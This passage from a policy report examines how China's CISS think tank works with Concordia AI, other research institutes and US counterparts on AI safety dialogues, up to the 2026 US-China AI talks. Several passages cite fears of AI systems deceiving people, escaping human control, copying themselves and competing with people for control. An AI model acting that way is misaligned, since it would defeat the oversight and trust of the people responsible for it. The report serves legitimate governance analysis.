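A joint statement from July 2025, the "Shanghai Consensus", offers a better link. Scientists and policy experts from China and other countries issued it in Shanghai at the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It warns that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. It asks developers for assurances that their models are safe, and asks governments and others to commit to red lines that can be checked. Fu and research scientists from the laboratory signed it, as did Xue, Yao and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Their signatures show that they agree about the danger, but not that CISS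 and the laboratory have agreed to work on it together.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI has dealt directly with all the other institutions described here. Carnegie Council's *Brian Tse* lists Concordia AI's founder as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Much of Concordia AI's work consists of bringing Chinese and foreign experts together. Its forum at the 2024 World AI Conference included Zhou Bowen and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both returned for the 2026 edition, where Xue also spoke.

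Concordia AI's first workshop with CISS, on "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI", took place around the 2025 conference. The other hosts were I-AIIG, the Carnegie Endowment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab. The same six organisations held a second workshop during the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Concordia AI describes it as a Track II meeting on preparing for and managing crises caused by advanced AI. CISS also held its talks with European and American experts in Munich that month.

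The subject suits CISS well, given the crisis scenarios in its other dialogues. The same group met twice within about seven months, so this looks more like a continuing partnership than a nominal one. The results are harder to judge because Concordia AI published only a few lines on each workshop, and the first followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not say who said it.

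Their contact goes back at least to the 2023 forum, where Concordia AI ran a session on frontier AI. Tse moderated the panel with Chen Qi. According to Concordia AI, Chen said expert communities around the world must keep working together from the bottom up. He also wanted politicians to talk less about competition, such as export controls, and more about common interests.

At the end of that session, Concordia AI released a draft report on best practices for frontier AI safety. Its co-authors were the Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance research center, a Tsinghua center that studies large AI models, and I-AIIG. CISS was on the panel but was not a co-author. In March 2024, Concordia AI and CAICT jointly asked for examples of good practice in frontier safety. Concordia AI had written or technical projects with I-AIIG, the laboratory and CAICT, while its documented joint work with CISS consists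 of meetings.

Concordia AI also tests models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but progress on preventing loss of control had stalled. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Misuse and loss of control are the two dangers that CISS most often raises with the Americans, so the results would be useful to its researchers.

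Foreigners who don't read Chinese may well come across CISS through Concordia AI's newsletter and its annual *State of AI Safety in China* report. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarized Chinese experts' hopes, starting with those of two people from CISS. One of them, Xiao, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on testing, or scenario exercises that the two countries could run together or in parallel.

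The other was Sun Chenghao, who wanted to build on the agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons. Sun would first extend it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and bring it into the UN. Sun also wanted China and the United States to work out more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree on red lines for its use.

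Concordia AI cautioned that such opinions are not government policy, though they help shape the debate in China. It printed them alongside proposals from a scholar at Fudan University and an essay by Da Wei's former employer, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations.

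## How does CISS work with other security and foreign-policy think tanks?

CISS works with other foreign-policy institutions mostly through individual scholars. People employed elsewhere write for its AI project, hold fellowships and attend its meetings, and some of its staff join dialogues that other organisations run. There is much less evidence of formal agreements between the institutions.

### Outside members of the AI project

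Xiao and colleagues credit their June 2026 report to researchers from the CISS AI project team, but only three of the five authors, Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting, work at CISS. Lu Chuanying is a professor and vice dean at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Qi Haotian teaches security studies at Peking University.

Lu's connection to CISS goes back to at least 2023, when he worked at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a think tank under the city government. That October, SIIS published Lu, Tian, Feng and colleagues' *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (2023), a report on international rules for AI. Its author notes also describe Lu as a specially invited expert at CISS, and it ends with a profile of the center, so SIIS may have regarded CISS as a partner in the work. Lu has since moved to Tongji and still writes for CISS, which suggests the tie is personal.

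In the June report, Lu compares Chinese and American approaches to artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and reason across many fields. He thinks the United States relies on a few companies to keep making models more capable. China, whose strategy documents don't use the term "artificial general intelligence", spreads AI through the economy and has the state coordinate computing power, data and applications. Lu sees a risk of instability in the American approach, and of high coordination costs and unpredictable breakthroughs in the Chinese one.

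Qi's chapter on military AI contains the report's most detailed proposal. Like Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, Qi wants a channel for AI emergencies, but with a deliberately narrow job. Officials would use it to find out whether an apparent AI failure is real, confined to one place, faked or spreading, and would leave the question of blame for later. Each side would send a few facts:

- when the incident happened
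- which sector it affected
- how confident the sender is about who caused it
- any signs that someone faked it
- what the sender has done to contain it

This might partly answer Carla Freeman's objection that Chinese officials avoid talking until their leaders have settled on a response. A short factual form should need less political approval than a conversation, though someone would still have to authorise it.

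Dong applies similar reasoning to disinformation. If a fake video set off a crisis, Dong would give the two governments a few hours to consult before responding in public. Dong also wants labels showing the origin of AI-generated images to stay readable when the images cross the border.

The center's list of 33 fellows includes many more outsiders. CISS describes 17 of them as non-resident. They include Gu Dengchen, who runs policy and regulation research at Alibaba's research institute, Zhao Minghao of Fudan's Center for American Studies, and Li Li, a former professor at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army. Yao Jinxiang, a postdoctoral fellow, also works at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank.

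The list covers the whole center, including people who study the sea or the economy, so being a fellow doesn't mean someone works on AI. The list also leaves out Qi, who evidently works on AI.

In May 2023, Zhang Tuosheng was both a principal researcher at the Grandview Institution and a member of CISS's academic committee, according to China-US Focus. Grandview is a Beijing think tank that runs its own talks with Americans, and the committee advises CISS on its research. It is unclear whether Zhang still holds both posts.

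### How an official text reached the AI glossary

Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote CISS's paper on "loss of control," *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He comes from outside CISS but belongs to the CISS project's working group on terminology. According to the paper, Xiao reviewed the text and Da Wei, the center's director, issued it.

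Li found no established Chinese definition of loss of control over AI, so Li turned to the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. This official guidance describes a future in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. Under Li's own, broader definition, people have lost control if an AI system doesn't work towards the goals they intended, or if they can't effectively supervise it and intervene. Read literally, the first condition would cover many ordinary malfunctions.

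Li also lists two narrower kinds of loss of control. The first, from a 2025 white paper on AI agents, is an agent departing from its intended behaviour, with unpredictable physical consequences. The second, from the framework, concerns knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might use AI to obtain. English-speaking specialists would normally call this misuse, because the AI may be doing what its user wants. Americans who negotiated a promise to prevent "loss of control" might not realise that their Chinese counterparts were including this kind of misuse in the term.

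The last part of the paper draws on Li's field, international law, which has two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as fund, train or equip it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts. Li suggests applying both tests to AI systems by analogy, but doesn't choose between them. The choice could matter a great deal after an accident, since a government might have built and deployed a weapon without ordering the strike that went wrong.

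TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published the original framework in September 2024. Version 2.0 followed a year later. The national cybersecurity emergency team led the work on it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and research institutes and companies helped write it.

The glossary therefore brings official wording into the dialogue with Brookings, even if nobody from the cybersecurity authorities attends. Technical bodies publish a text, a scholar quotes it, and CISS edits and publishes the result for an exchange in which each side explains its terms. This probably helps the Americans understand how Chinese officials use these words, but it makes the glossary less useful as an independent Chinese opinion. There is no evidence that the authorities asked CISS to promote the framework.

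### The January 2026 forum

CISS also brings outside scholars together in person. Nearly 30 experts attended its Forum on Artificial Intelligence and International Security on 14 January 2026. CISS's account, republished by CGAIG (2026), an AI governance center at Fudan University, lists people from the National Defense University, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and Peking, Fudan, Tongji and Tsinghua universities. All the institutions named were Chinese, whereas CISS's symposium three months earlier was international.

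There were four themes:

- how AI is changing global security governance
- the militarization of AI and the risks it creates
- the spread of AI and threats from non-state actors
- rules for AI in international security, and China's proposals for them

The military session covered cyber, biological, nuclear and chemical dangers, and where to set limits on the use of AI. In the session on non-state actors, participants considered how terrorists and criminals could use AI systems that anyone can download. Topics in the final session included possible routes to arms control and the role of the United Nations.

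CISS's Xiao, Sun, Dong and Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, chaired the four sessions. The account doesn't include the other speakers' names or arguments, so it is unclear how much the military participants contributed.

The forum may have helped CISS prepare for its talks in Munich four weeks later, where misuse of AI by non-state actors was on the agenda with both the Europeans and the Americans. But CISS doesn't describe the forum as preparation, and the subject was common enough by then to come up anyway.

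### Other Chinese channels to the United States

Grandview's talks are closest to CISS's in subject. It held the third US–China Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue in Beijing on 16 and 17 December 2025 with Inter Mediate, a British conflict-mediation organisation. The China-United States Exchange Foundation, which supported the meeting, reported that participants discussed nuclear deterrence, crisis prevention and how AI affects nuclear security (CUSEF, 2025).

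The American side had even more senior military experience than the Brookings delegation, at least among the people CUSEF names. Mike Mullen is a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and James Ellis once commanded American nuclear forces. The Chinese participants included Sun Xiangli, from the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons.

Zhou Bo, a senior fellow at CISS, was there too. CUSEF identifies him by his former military post and doesn't mention CISS. A month later he chaired the session on AI rules at the CISS forum. Together with Zhang's two posts, this is good evidence that people, and probably ideas, move between Grandview and CISS, but it doesn't show that the institutions plan their dialogues together.

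AI seems to have been a smaller part of Grandview's meeting than of the Brookings dialogue. CUSEF lists three possible areas for cooperation: peaceful nuclear energy, non-proliferation and preventing nuclear terrorism.

Another channel deals mainly with business and technology. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy dialogue in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The 16 Chinese delegates included people from the semiconductor industry, electronics associations and universities. Two of them were Xiao, listed under both her CISS and I-AIIG titles, and Liang Zheng of I-AIIG. None of the others appears on CISS's list of fellows.

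Unlike Melanie Sisson and Jiang, who published separate national perspectives, these delegations agreed on a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). On AI, they recommended that:

- neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure
- the two governments start talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on compatible ways of testing models
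- leading laboratories and safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control
- both countries promote red lines for AI safety through the UN and other forums

The delegates also had trouble with vocabulary. They noted that the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, doesn't exactly match what Americans mean by "AI security". Xiao takes part in both dialogues, so she could carry lessons like this from one to the other.

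Some of the recommendations resemble proposals Xiao made about ten months later. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the English text of her *Foreign Policy* article, Xiao (2026) suggests identifying protected categories of critical infrastructure and drawing up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She may have developed these ideas partly in the digital economy talks, but she doesn't say so.

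The delegates also wanted closer links between Track II and official talks in 2026. They complained that official contacts were inadequate and inconsistent, and that unofficial meetings were often the only place for serious discussion.

### The official talks of 2026

The official AI talks planned for September took place as part of trade negotiations. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, had reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation. At the time, China was still deciding which ministry officials to send and wanted technical discussions more than political ones. Paul Triolo, an American member of the digital economy dialogue, expected the governments to begin by defining basic terms, such as "frontier AI model."

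Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this round of negotiations the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. He hoped they would reach a common view of the main risks, including non-state actors and AI agents that escape control, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

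The governments confirmed both arrangements at the end of Xi's state visit that week but still used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and promising another exchange "by November". The Chinese version uses "AI" and "in November".

Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit that month, Bessent set out American aims at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He wanted a channel for the two countries to warn each other about risks and an exchange of standards for testing large models, according to Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

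Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 principle on nuclear weapons, but his description wasn't consistent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and "major" operations at another. The second version would leave out many smaller strikes, and he doesn't explain in either what a human would have to do to count as involved.

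It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the promised November exchange. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The photo accompanied Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The public record doesn't show which think tanks, if any, contributed to the official talks. Neither Quartz's account of the planning nor the commerce ministry's statement mentions one. CISS and Brookings had also discussed the subjects Bessent listed in Munich, but he had been talking about non-state actors since May, and many other experts were worried about them too.

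Qi writes in the June report that Track II dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. Other remarks by members of the CISS project suggest that the dialogues' link to policy was weaker than they wanted. Qi also calls for breaking through bureaucratic barriers so that experts' findings reach military decision-makers. Xiao complained in September that Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the talks. She described an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the power to act, and wanted more systematic channels between them.
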